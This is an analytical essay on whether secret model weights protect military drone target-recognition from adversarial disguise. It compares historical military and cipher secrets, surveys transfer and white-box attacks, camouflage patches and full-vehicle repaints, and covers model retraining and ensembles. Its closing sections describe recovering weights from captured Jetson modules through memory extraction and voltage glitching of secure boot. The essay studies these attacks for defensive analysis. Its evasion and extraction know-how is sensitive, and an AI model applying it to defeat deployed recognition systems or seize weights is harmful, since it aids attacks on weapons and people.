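The dates for the six secrets below are known well enough to compare. Three of the secrets were military, and three were ciphers that manufacturers kept secret inside mass-market or widely sold equipment. The dates for the ciphers are when they became public, so an intelligence service may have known earlier.

| Secret | First use | When it got out | Working answer or attack |
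|---|---|---|---|
| Norden bombsight, an American aiming computer for bombers | Combat from 1941–42 | About 1938, through a spy at the factory | None that depended on the secret |
| Proximity fuze, a radio that detonates a shell near its target | January 1943, at sea | December 1944 at the earliest | None known before the war in Europe ended |
| H2S, a British radar that mapped the ground from a bomber | 30 January 1943 | 2–3 February 1943, from a crashed bomber | A warning receiver, from about autumn 1943 |
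| A5/1, the cipher for GSM mobile phone calls | 1991 | Outline in 1994, full design in 1999 | Practical attacks from about 2000 |
| Cipher of the MIFARE Classic contactless card | 1994 | December 2007 | 2008 |
| Ciphers of TETRA, a radio system for police and emergency services | Standard from the mid-1990s | 2023 | A practical attack on one of them, published at the same time |

American crews swore an oath to protect the Norden bombsight, but Herman Lang, an inspector at the factory, had already passed drawings to German intelligence. The loss did little harm, because knowing how the sight calculated an aiming point did not help anyone on the ground avoid the bombs, and smoke over a target hampered every optical sight. Losing model weights is more damaging, because the enemy can use them directly to search for a disguise that fools the model.

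The Allies protected the proximity fuze by reducing the chance of capture instead of limiting the number of shells. They at first allowed its use mainly over water, where a dud would sink, and in 1944 they also fired it at flying bombs over southern England, where duds fell on friendly ground. Ground troops in Europe got it only in December 1944, for the fighting in the Ardennes. By some accounts the Germans overran a store of the fuzes in that battle, but they had less than five months left in the war to devise an answer, so the secret outlasted the need for it. Because of these restrictions, Allied artillery did without a much deadlier shell for nearly two years.

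The British bomber radar H2S is the closest parallel to a drone. British leaders had argued over whether to risk its central component, the cavity magnetron, over enemy territory. The Germans recovered a set from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam a few nights after the radar's first operation. German engineers took roughly eight months to field Naxos, a receiver that detected the radar's signals, and later versions helped night fighters find the bombers. In November 1943 the British began using a set with a shorter wavelength that the early Naxos receivers could not pick up, but most bombers kept the older radar and could still be detected.

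The three ciphers stayed secret far longer, for 8, 13 and about 28 years, although anyone could buy a phone, a card or a radio and the capture time was therefore close to zero. Extracting a cipher from a chip took skill and equipment, and few people outside governments had a strong reason to try. Once researchers published the designs, the owners could not change them quickly because operators had built phones, ticket gates and emergency networks around them. The weak ciphers remained in service for years. These cases resemble the model kept for 60 months, in which a little extra delay barely changes the total exposure.

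An enemy at war has a motive to uncover a secret, which most people lacked with the ciphers, so the eight months for H2S are a better guide to how long a weapon's secret will last than the 28 years for TETRA. But six chosen cases can't establish a rate, and any such list omits secrets that never came out.

The fuze policy has a modern counterpart in interceptor drones. Ukraine is scaling up production of these drones to counter jet-powered Shaheds, and the interceptors' wreckage falls mostly on Ukrainian ground. A recognition model used only on interceptors could stay out of Russian hands for much longer than the same model on an attack drone, even if Ukraine launched thousands of interceptors. An attack drone has to fly to the enemy, so its makers can lower p only by making the model harder to extract from the wreckage.

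## How much harder is a model to fool when its weights are secret?

Delaying the enemy's access to a model's weights is useful only if the enemy could fool the model better with the weights than by working on a surrogate. Researchers test this by comparing white-box attacks, transfer attacks and plain guesses. Most of the measurements use small photographs with tiny pixel changes, and only a few involve vehicles seen from the air.

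### Nine attacks on 181 models

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, the broadest comparison of surrogates, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine published attacks on 181 image classifiers. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, which is easier than a drone's task because the drone's model must also find the object. The pictures came from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes). The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person would see the same picture.

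Some of the models were defended, which usually means their developers had trained them on altered images with the correct labels. Fenaux and colleagues set aside 18 models as surrogates, built the attacks on those, and counted how often the remaining models mislabelled the altered images. Some surrogates were undefended, and for each collection they also used three defended ones, the weakest, the middle and the strongest available. The table shows the average error over the nine attacks, with a range for the three defended surrogates.

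| Models under attack | Error with no attack | Error, undefended surrogate | Error, defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |

Keeping the weights secret gave undefended CIFAR-10 models little protection. Nine attacks raised their error from 6% to 77% on average, and that average includes weak attacks that no competent enemy would choose. The best attack, LGV, raised it to 98%. On ImageNet the best attack reached 71%, so secrecy protected those models somewhat more.

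Defended models were much harder to fool, with an average error of 15% to 21% on CIFAR-10, depending on the surrogate. Attacks generally worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. The strongest attack on the defended CIFAR-10 models, VNI-FGSM, caused a 16% error when built on an undefended surrogate and 29% when built on a defended one. Earlier evaluations used only undefended surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues argue that this made defended models look safer than they are.

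The surrogate did not have to be a good model, either. Fenaux and colleagues also tested ten defended CIFAR-10 models, ranging from weak to strong, as surrogates. A surrogate's strength did not reliably predict how well its attacks transferred. An army with less skilled engineers could therefore attack about as well as one that can build a first-rate model.

These attackers' surrogates had been trained on the same collection of images as the targets, an advantage that an army may lack. An army trying to fool an enemy drone does not know which images its makers used. It can guess fairly well, though, because the drone must recognise the army's vehicles, and the army can photograph those from every side.

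### What hiding a defence is worth

If attackers do better by matching the target, a defender might gain by hiding whether its model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this with two games. In the simultaneous game, the defender chooses a defended or undefended model and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and neither knows the other's choice. In the disclosure game, the defender announces its choice first and the attacker responds. The attacker wants the highest error and the defender wants the lowest. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the errors are:

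| | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses an undefended surrogate** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Attacker uses a defended surrogate** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who must announce its choice of model should choose a defended one. The attacker then picks a defended surrogate, and the error is 36.41%, compared with 58.16% if the defender announces an undefended model.

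A defender who can hide the choice does slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. This is because the undefended model makes fewer errors, 34.84% against 36.41%, when the attacker has prepared for a defended one. The best policy is to use the undefended model 21.53% of the time, at random. An attacker with an undefended surrogate then causes an average error of

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 36.07%

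and an attacker with a defended surrogate causes

0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07%.

The attacker gets the same result either way, so no choice of attack can push the error above 36.07%. Hiding the defender's choice lowers that maximum by 0.34 percentage points.

Hiding the choice saves nothing against the same attack on CIFAR-10. A defended model makes fewer errors there whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender has no reason to mix. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both datasets. Hiding the choice saved between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose freely among the nine attacks, secrecy saved 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

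Fenaux and colleagues conclude that openness can be at odds with security, and that the defender's loss is notable given how little it reveals. But the benefit of secrecy is small, and it depends on a rule of the disclosure game that makes the defender announce one definite model. If the defender could instead publish the odds, 21.53% undefended and 78.47% defended, and hide only which model it had drawn, it would lose nothing, because the attacker's best average result would still be 36.07%. This arrangement would fit Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method would be public and only the draw secret.

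Both games also assume that the weights stay secret. Fenaux and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because owners usually guard the weights closely. That is a fair assumption for a model on a company's own servers, but not for one on a drone. Once the enemy has captured a drone intact, it hardly matters whether they knew beforehand that its model was defended.

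### With the weights in hand

The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how defended models perform when attackers have the weights. It applies a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, with the same limit of 8 steps on CIFAR-10 images. In April 2026 the best model labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. An ordinary undefended model scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

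Having the weights raises an attacker's success rate against an undefended CIFAR-10 model from 98%, with the best transfer attack, to 100%, so secrecy gives almost no protection there. It helps defended models more. The middle entry of the 99 on the leaderboard is wrong on about 43% of images when the attacker has the weights. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from the same source, and those were wrong on 12% of images with no attack and 29% under the best transfer attack. The two sets of models are not identical, but a rough comparison suggests that a surrogate gives an attacker a little over half of the extra errors that the weights would give. Secret weights therefore work best as an added layer on a model that already has a defence, and poorly as the only protection.

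By the same figures, models are far from meeting Kerckhoffs's requirement. An enemy who captures the best CIFAR-10 model can find changes that fool it on about 21 of every 100 images it would otherwise label correctly. The problem gets worse with more classes. On a similar collection with 100 classes, attacks reduce the accuracy of the best model on RobustBench from 75.22% to 42.66%.

Defences have improved. A widely used training method from 2018 scores 44% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, thirty points below the current best. But the top model in April 2026 dated from 2024. It is hard to say whether the record stood that long because the problem is difficult or because researchers lost interest in this benchmark.

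Some published defences failed under closer testing because they relied on something like obscurity. Many attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how the error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Some defences make the gradient useless or hard to compute without improving the model's judgement. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, excludes several such types because they often "only make gradient-based attacks harder but do not substantially improve robustness". One defence from 2020 that remains on the leaderboard kept 18.5% accuracy under the standard attacks, but only 7.4% when researchers searched longer, partly with an attack that needs no gradient. A developer who tests only with the usual attacks could easily mistake such a defence for a real one, and an army might discover the weakness only after the enemy had studied a captured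 copy.

### Cars seen from above

Tests on small photographs let the attacker alter every pixel by a tiny amount. Someone hiding a truck from a drone can repaint the whole truck but can't change the rest of the scene or control the light. It isn't obvious whether this difference makes secret weights more or less useful, so studies of vehicles seen from the air are better evidence than the leaderboard.

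Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, compared all three kinds of attacker on the same cars, with each attacker placing one patch on the car's roof. The attacker with neither weights nor surrogate used a random pattern. The attacker with a surrogate had a car detector trained on aerial photographs, which the defenders had trained further on several hundred images of the site to make their own model. The white-box attacker had the defenders' finished model. The table gives the detector's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that a car is present. Users normally discard anything below 0.5. The "hardened" detector uses the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, which is to train on images with random patches on the cars and the background blacked out.

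| Scene and detector | No patch | Random patch | Patch from surrogate | White-box patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over a car park, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Drone over a car park, hardened | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Fixed camera over a street, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Fixed camera over a street, hardened | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

A random patch did almost nothing to the detector on the drone. Against the ordinary detector, the surrogate patch reduced confidence about three quarters as much as the white-box patch did in both scenes. The difference can still matter. Over the car park, average confidence stayed just above the usual cut-off of 0.5 with the surrogate patch and fell below it with the white-box patch, although individual cars varied widely around both averages.

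However, the surrogate was unusually close to its target. The defenders' model was derived from it, much as a weapon's retrained model is derived from an older version, and Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker the defenders' training images. In their one test on a less closely related model, a patch made for the large detector YOLOv3 reduced the confidence of the much smaller YOLOv11n from 0.66 to 0.55 on average. YOLOv11n takes up 5 megabytes instead of 241, so it is a more likely choice for a cheap drone. An army that builds its own model from unpublished data might therefore gain more from secrecy than the table suggests, while an army that fine-tunes a published model should expect less.

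Their white-box figures also probably overstate how well the defence works. When they varied the details of the attack on their own hardened detector, the best variant reduced the detector's confidence over the street to 0.48, compared with 0.62 for the standard attack. White-box results in general show what one set of attackers managed, and an enemy with a captured model and more time might do better.

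All the figures in the table come from patches added to the images digitally. Wang and colleagues also printed the surrogate patch, fixed it to the roofs of real cars and filmed the cars from the same street camera. The ordinary detector's confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.38, nearly the same as with the digital patch. They did not print a white-box patch, so the physical test does not measure how much knowing the weights would have helped.

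In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed white-box patches, which are designed using the detector's weights. In digital tests, patches on the ground around the vehicle worked best and cut the detector's score by about 86%. On a real vehicle, a patch on the roof worked better, leaving the detector with between 20% and 34% of its normal score. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. Even with the weights from a captured drone, an army would still need to photograph its painted vehicles from the air before relying on the paint.

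Distance and weather make this more uncertain. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares several vehicle camouflage patterns in different light and weather. The detector's average precision on undisguised vehicles was about 90 out of 100. This score rises as a detector finds more vehicles and raises fewer false alarms. One earlier pattern lowered it to between 53 and 74, depending on the conditions. Greater distance weakens the detector but also blurs the pattern, so the disguise does not necessarily work better from far away.

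The most striking transfer results come from disguises that cover the whole vehicle. For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), Fang, Gong and colleagues worked at Carnegie Mellon University with the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded them. They trained an image generator to repaint cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand so that the cars fooled a particular detector and resembled their surroundings or common features such as trees and grass. They then tested the repainted cars on other detectors.

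One detector, ViTDet, scored 97.8 on ordinary cars, 12.4 on cars that Fang and colleagues had repainted using its weights, and 33.7 on cars they had repainted using a different detector as a surrogate. Secrecy helped ViTDet, though 33.7 is still a very poor score. It did not help Faster R-CNN, which scored 98.3 on ordinary cars, 22.9 when the attackers used its weights, and only 11.4 when they used a surrogate. Two other detectors scored between 19 and 39 on cars repainted without their weights.

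A disguise that changes the whole car probably removes features that every detector relies on, whatever its weights, such as the contrast between the car and the ground. Fang and colleagues also tested two published patch methods with the detectors' weights available, and the detectors still scored between 89 and 97. In their tests, a full repaint made without the weights lowered the scores far more than a patch made with them. The size of the difference is doubtful, because researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, and the patches of Wang and colleagues did much better.

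These were mostly edited photographs, too. Fang and colleagues also projected the repainted surfaces onto small 3D-printed cars, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped, but they did not drive a full-size repainted car under a drone. They acknowledge that their method does not model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint. Paint matched to a car's immediate surroundings would also have to change each time the car moved, so they developed the version that imitates common features of the landscape.

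Even so, their figures suggest that secret weights may protect a drone less against a repainted truck than the leaderboard's results for tiny pixel changes imply. An enemy who captures the model can still test a disguise on it beforehand, which a surrogate doesn't allow. Scores without the weights ranged from 11 to 39, and an attacker who had never seen the target could not have known in advance where in that range a disguise would fall. For an army deciding whether to move a column of trucks in daylight, knowing this may matter more than the average difference in scores.

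### Tyres on the bombers

Armies sometimes try to fool a model without having captured it. In autumn 2023 satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked repeatedly. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) explains that Ukraine had by then received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, whose infrared seekers compare their images with a stored library of targets. The article does not mention a captured seeker, and the trick does not require one, because anybody can guess that the library, or the training images of a recognition model, shows bombers without tyres.

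Russia has not explained the tyres, and some observers thought they were a crude shield against drones. The better-supported explanation came in September 2024 from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings (The Defense Post, *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles*, 2024). She was speaking about models in general, though, and gave no test results for any weapon that Ukraine uses.

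The evidence that tyres protect aircraft in practice is poor. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Ukrainian site Defense Express pointed out that Tu-22M3 bombers had been hit at the Olenya air base although all the Tu-22M3s there were covered. It added that a model can learn to recognise covered aircraft if its developers train it on images of them. The hits do not settle whether tyres work against recognition, since a drone can strike a parked aircraft by flying to its coordinates. In controlled tests by Wang and colleagues, however, an unoptimised patch barely affected a detector that its owners had trained for the site. Tyres may do better because they cover more of the aircraft than one patch covers of a car and change its outline, but nobody has published a measurement.

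Besides the tyres, Russia painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, probably as decoys. When Ukraine began using Storm Shadow, Russian crews repainted ships of the Black Sea Fleet with large dark areas. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* interprets this as an effort to break up the outline that the missile looks for. These measures, like the plastic sheeting around Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks, cost very little compared with what they protect, so an army can afford to try them without knowing whether they will work.

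If a guess at how to fool a model takes little effort, the enemy can easily replace it with another. Moore was concerned about how long it takes to retrain a model when the enemy changes a target's appearance. If retraining takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something other than tyres on the wings the next day and break the model again.

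## Can model weights do the work of a cryptographic key?

Moore was describing an army that retrains its model because the enemy has changed how its aircraft look. An army might also retrain because the enemy has captured a drone, much as signallers change the key after losing a radio. It would accept that the enemy knows the architecture but keep the weights secret. If that worked, the weights would be the key, and the model would meet Kerckhoffs's principle.

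In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) cite Kerckhoffs and tell people who build defences against adversarial examples to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They let a defender keep a small amount of information secret, but it must generally be easy to replace and impossible to extract. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must learn nothing about the secret. A defence can therefore rely on random numbers that it draws afresh for each input, but not on a fixed list of numbers that it adds to every output, because anyone who knows what the output should have been can find the list by subtraction.

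The two conditions take for granted that the owner of a cipher key picks each new key at random, so the old key is no help in reading messages sent under the new one. For weights to work as a key, the old weights must likewise be no help in attacking a model that uses new ones.

### What a working copy gives away

Weights fail the extraction condition even if nobody can read the file. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studied a malicious customer who can show pictures to a purchased model and see its labels, but not its weights. Three published attacks of this kind fooled the customer's own copy on 96–97% of the CIFAR-10 photographs that it had labelled correctly, and on 99% of the traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues consider a million queries feasible, which would take about an hour at their model's speed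 of 3.5 milliseconds per picture.

The enemy can make very few such queries of a drone in flight, since they see only what it dives at. If they capture a drone that still runs, they can make as many as they like, though the only output they see may be its steering commands, which are harder to interpret than a label. By contrast, an enemy who captures a radio with a modern cipher can make it encrypt any number of chosen messages and still get no practical help in finding the key.

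### The price of new weights

An AES key can be as short as 16 bytes, and a computer can generate a new one in far less than a second. Producing new weights takes computing time and sometimes new photographs, and then someone has to test the weights and load them onto every drone.

Computing time is probably the smallest of these burdens. Training starts from random numbers generated from a value called a seed, so a second run on the same images with a new seed produces different weights. Zhang and colleagues needed about 3,800 seconds on one data-centre processor to train an extra copy of their CIFAR-10 model. A detector for large aerial photographs would take longer, but an army can use many processors.

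Whether the army needs new photographs depends on why it is retraining. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) showed that an owner can replace a leaked model using only the original training images. But if the army is retraining because the enemy has put tyres on its bombers, it needs pictures of bombers with tyres.

Testing is harder to speed up. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that certified robustness, the share of images on which a model provably keeps the right answer under any sufficiently small change, varies widely between models that differ only in their random seed. Picking the best of several models does not reliably fix this, because a seed that does well on one set of test images may do poorly on another. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation between results on two test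 sets was as low as 31%. A new set of weights can therefore be worse than the old one by chance, and an army that checks it on one set of photographs may not notice.

The new weights then have to reach the weapons. Google had published the weights of Magika, a model that identifies file types, and used the same weights in Gmail to decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that they could get a malicious file past it, and Google's engineers then changed the model in Gmail. That one change protected every user, whereas an army has to update each drone, including those in storage. The published figures for Ukraine, where a new Russian modification can appear every two or three months, do not separate retraining from changes to engines and radios.

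The army also has to know when to replace its weights. Ding and colleagues assume that the owner notices the leak, but the owner of a lost drone seldom learns whether it burned or landed whole. Signallers deal with this by changing keys on a schedule, as German Enigma operators did every day. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) applies the idea to an online service that retires its whole pool of models after a set number of queries. For a drone, the army could count launches instead. Suppose again that one launch in 200 ends in an intact capture. To keep the chance of losing a model before its retirement below 50%, the army would have to replace it every 138 launches. At the rate Russia launched jet-powered Shaheds in September 2026, that means about 20 new models a month. Testers and depots probably could not keep up with that, though computers could.

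### Attacks that outlive the model

Two cipher keys can be unrelated, but two models that recognise trucks must agree on nearly every picture of a truck, and they tend to make some of the same mistakes. Researchers measure this overlap with transfer attacks.

Nasr and colleagues trained a substitute for Magika with the same architecture and similar files but a different seed. Attacks that changed ten bytes of a file fooled the real model 35% of the time when built on the substitute, compared with 90% when built on the real weights. Zhang and colleagues also changed only the seed, and compared ten models for each type of image in all 90 ordered pairs. Ding and colleagues did more to make their versions differ. They mixed a different set of artificial images into the training data for each version, trained 50 candidates and chose eight that shared few weaknesses. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10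 images fell only slightly, from 92.1% for the original model to an average of 91.4%.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests whether attacks carry over between architectures, using models that compare two aerial images of the same place and label what has changed. Attacks seldom did. The highest transfer rates were mostly between models with the same or a related encoder, the part that turns pixels into features.

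| What differs between the models | Success on the model used to build the attack | Success on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, CIFAR-10 (Zhang and colleagues) | 96–97% | 5.5–27% |
| Seed, traffic signs (Zhang and colleagues) | 99% | 5.4–7.8% |
| Seed, file types (Nasr and colleagues) | 90% | 35% |
| Added training images, three tasks (Ding and colleagues) | 100%, as they counted only attacks that worked | 2–19% on average |
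| Architecture, aerial images (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*) | 88% | 4.4% on average, 27% at most |

Most of these rates are low, which favours the defender, but they probably understate what a determined enemy could do. The attacks Zhang and colleagues used look for the smallest change that fools the attacker's copy, and a change that barely fools one model is likely to fail on the next. An army painting a truck has no reason to keep the change that small. Ding and colleagues used a stronger attack on the same CIFAR-10 images and found that a new seed did not give enough protection. The low averages they report come from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label. Someone hiding a truck would accept any wrong label, and attacks with that looser goal transfer more easily. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks designed to transfer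 did far better on undefended CIFAR-10 models.

An enemy can also combine models. When Nasr and colleagues built their attacks on many substitutes, the success rate approached that of an attack on the real weights. Changing the architecture or the way Magika read a file made attacks harder, but training more substitutes raised the success rate again. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, 75.2% of attacks built on the first seven CIFAR-10 versions fooled the eighth. A filter that looks for inputs built on earlier versions cut this to 22.5%. But the filter blocks the input, so a drone using it would still miss a truck it flagged as suspicious, unless its makers programmed it to treat a known disguise as a target.

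How the army retrains also matters. It is quicker to continue training the old model on some new images. But in the tests on cars seen from above, a patch built on the model the defenders started from did about three quarters as much damage as one built on their final weights. Training again from random weights, as Ding and colleagues did, probably makes the versions differ more, but it takes more computing and the army has to test the result as a new model.

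An army that captures a model trained to resist attacks gets a better tool for attacking that model's successor than an ordinary model would provide. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on these defended models transfer better to other models, including those with different architectures, than attacks built on ordinary models, and that they do the most harm to other defended models. When an attack built on one defended vision transformer, a common architecture, was used against another, the second model's accuracy fell to about 12%.

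### Why retraining can still be worth it

Old weights do not need to become completely useless to the enemy for replacement to help. Suppose that a disguise works 90% of the time against the model that the enemy used to design it, and 35% of the time against the next version, as in the Gmail experiment. The enemy needs five months to build a new disguise for each version, and the army replaces its model every six. Each version then faces old disguises for five months and one made for it in the last month. The disguises work on average

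(5 × 35% + 1 × 90%) / 6 = 44%

of the time, compared with 90% if the army never replaces the model. If old weights were as useless as an old key, the figure would be 15%. Under these assumptions, retraining achieves roughly three fifths of what a change of key would.

Retraining also stops the enemy from testing a disguise beforehand on a captured copy. In this example, 65% of the old disguises fail against the new version, and the enemy cannot tell which ones without capturing it.

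The example probably overstates how well retraining would work against a disguise that covers the whole vehicle. Full repaints worked well even when researchers designed them without the detector's weights, so new weights may give little protection against them. Training on pictures of repainted cars would be more useful, and an army can do that whether or not anyone has captured its model.

### A different model in every drone

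An army can also field several versions at once, so that one capture reveals only some of its weapons. Suppose that it spreads *k* versions evenly over its drones and the enemy captures one. If a disguise works with probability *w* against the captured version and *t* against each of the others, its average success is

w/k + t(1 − 1/k)

With the Gmail figures of 90% and 35%, using two versions reduces the disguise's success rate from 90% to 62.5%, using four reduces it to about 49%, and using ten reduces it to 40.5%. No number of versions can bring it below 35%, so the first few provide most of the benefit.

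The benefit may be larger when drones attack together, as about six Molniyas did over Zaporizhzhia. If all six carry the same captured model, a disguise that fools one will usually fool the rest. If they carry six versions that the enemy has never seen, and the versions make mistakes independently, the chance that the disguise fools all six is 0.35<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.2%. Real models share mistakes, so the true chance is higher, up to 35% if all six always fail together. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related criticism of defences that choose at random among three to six known models, since an attacker may find one input that fools them all. It proposes having the device generate its own models after delivery. This would spare depots the work, but nobody could test those models before the army used them.

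The protection weakens as the enemy captures more copies. Collecting all *k* versions takes on average k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) intact captures, which is about 8 for four versions and 29 for ten. With one capture per 200 launches, collecting ten versions would take about 5,900 launches, or a little over two months at September's launch rate for the jet-powered Shaheds. The enemy also does not need every version. Zhang and colleagues found that combining copies made attacks on an unseen copy more successful, although the increase was gradual.

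Training 10,000 separate copies at 3,800 seconds each would take 100 processors between four and five days. Testing each copy on 10,000 stored images, at 3.5 milliseconds per image, would take only 35 seconds. But the army could not fly all 10,000 copies against real targets. It would have to test a sample and trust the training method for the rest, which is hard to justify given the wide variation between seeds. It would also need records of which drone carries which copy, or its engineers could not tell whether a run of misses came from the enemy's paint or from a bad model.

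Zhang and colleagues use fewer resources by adding a small secret component to each copy of one trained model, rather than training every copy separately. The best version needs 2 kilobytes of storage per copy and lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 94.5%. For one type of attack on traffic signs, 0.5% of attempts carried over from one copy to another, compared with 7% for separately trained copies. But the method assumes the attacker cannot read the weights. Every copy contains the same original model, so an enemy who opens one drone could probably target the shared part.

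Some defences add a true secret key to the model's processing. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) scrambled each image with a secret key and suggested giving every self-driving car a separate one. Nasr and colleagues added a keyed step to the model Gmail uses to identify file types. Even a well-resourced attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Neither defence protects a unit if the enemy has captured its key along with the weights, and Nasr and colleagues do not know whether theirs would work on tasks with subtler patterns than file types.

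## Can a captured weapon be kept from revealing its model?

Encrypting the model has the same problem as building a secret key into it. A drone that finds its target without a radio link must carry the model, the program that runs it, and whatever is needed to decrypt the model.

Gilkarov and Dubin's *AI-MTD* describes a lock for models on computers with a network connection. The lock shuffles a model's weights and keeps the map that restores their order on a cloud service, which gives it only to authorised users. A thief who steals the file alone can't use it. A drone under jamming cannot contact the service, so its crew would have to load the map before launch, and the drone would then carry both the map and the weights.

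The crew can still limit how long the key survives. If they load it just before launch and the drone holds it only in working memory, it disappears when the power fails, leaving only the encrypted file in the wreck. This doesn't help if the battery stays connected. Memory chips can also keep their contents briefly without power, and Naskar (2026) notes in *Tessera* that attacks exploiting this are well documented on consumer hardware. Crews would also need a supply of keys near the front, where the enemy might capture them.

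### Locking the storage and the start-up

Encrypted storage would have stopped Ukrainian officials from reading the terrain images and code on the unencrypted Molniya module, but it protects data only while the computer is switched off. To use the model, the drone has to decrypt the weights into memory, which on Nvidia's Jetson modules the main processor shares with the graphics processor that runs the model.

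Naskar loaded three published models onto a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older relative of the Orin modules in Russian drones, and recovered every byte of their weights from memory. The attack required administrator rights on the module but did not depend on a software flaw. Encryption therefore offers little protection unless something also keeps the captor from gaining those rights.

Secure boot is meant to stop a captor from starting a captured module with their own operating system. As the module starts, each program checks the digital signature on the next, so the module runs only software that its builder has approved. The captor might still find a flaw in that software or attack the chip that makes the checks.

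In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues defeated secure boot on the Jetson TX2, the module in Russia's Klin drone, by briefly disturbing its power supply. Their equipment was cheap and easy to buy. An automated search first succeeded after about eight hours, and they could then repeat the attack in under ten seconds. They extracted the chip's start-up code and the keys that decrypt software loaded later. They did not extract a neural network, but an attacker with that much control could decrypt the manufacturer's installed software.

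The eight hours do not include preparation, such as working out undocumented parts of the chip. Leaked source code for an earlier Nvidia chip helped a great deal. Nvidia confirmed the weakness and said that all its newer chips in this family had countermeasures, so the result does not show that an Orin would fail in the same way. A software update cannot easily fix the flaw in the TX2. Nvidia suggested tough resin and metal shielding to make the board harder to reach, but Bittner and colleagues replied that someone interested in a single device could move its chip to a new board. This applies to an enemy who wants the model, since one device is enough to get it.

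### A different key in each drone

If every drone encrypts its weights with the same key, an enemy who extracts the key from one can decrypt the weights on all the others. The TX2 has a similar weakness. Bittner and colleagues found signs that it contains 63 keys, one for each manufacturer, for protecting their secrets in the factory, and that nobody can change these keys after production.

Naskar proposes a separate key for every device, fixed inside its chip. The developer encrypts the model once with one key, then encrypts that key separately for each device. An enemy who finds one drone with a working computer and another with readable storage can no longer use the first to decrypt the model stored on the second. A key from one captured drone also cannot decrypt an update meant for the rest.

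Giving each drone its own key reduces the number of wrecks that are useful to the enemy, but a successful extraction does just as much damage, because drones of the same version share their weights.

### Protected areas inside the chip

Some processors have protected execution areas, often called enclaves, whose memory even the operating system cannot read. An enclave that also covered the graphics processor would stop the kind of extraction Naskar demonstrated, because administrator rights would no longer give access to the weights. It would also reduce the memory available to other programs. For example, reserving 2 gigabytes on a device with 8 would leave them only 6, even though the model uses a small part of its weights at any moment.

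Naskar instead proposes a circuit that decrypts each small block of weights as it enters the AI processor, so readable weights never reach the shared memory. By calculation, it would keep 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed. Nobody has manufactured the circuit, and the design assumes an enemy who does not open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its emissions. These exclusions matter for a captured drone because Bittner and colleagues used a power disturbance on the TX2.

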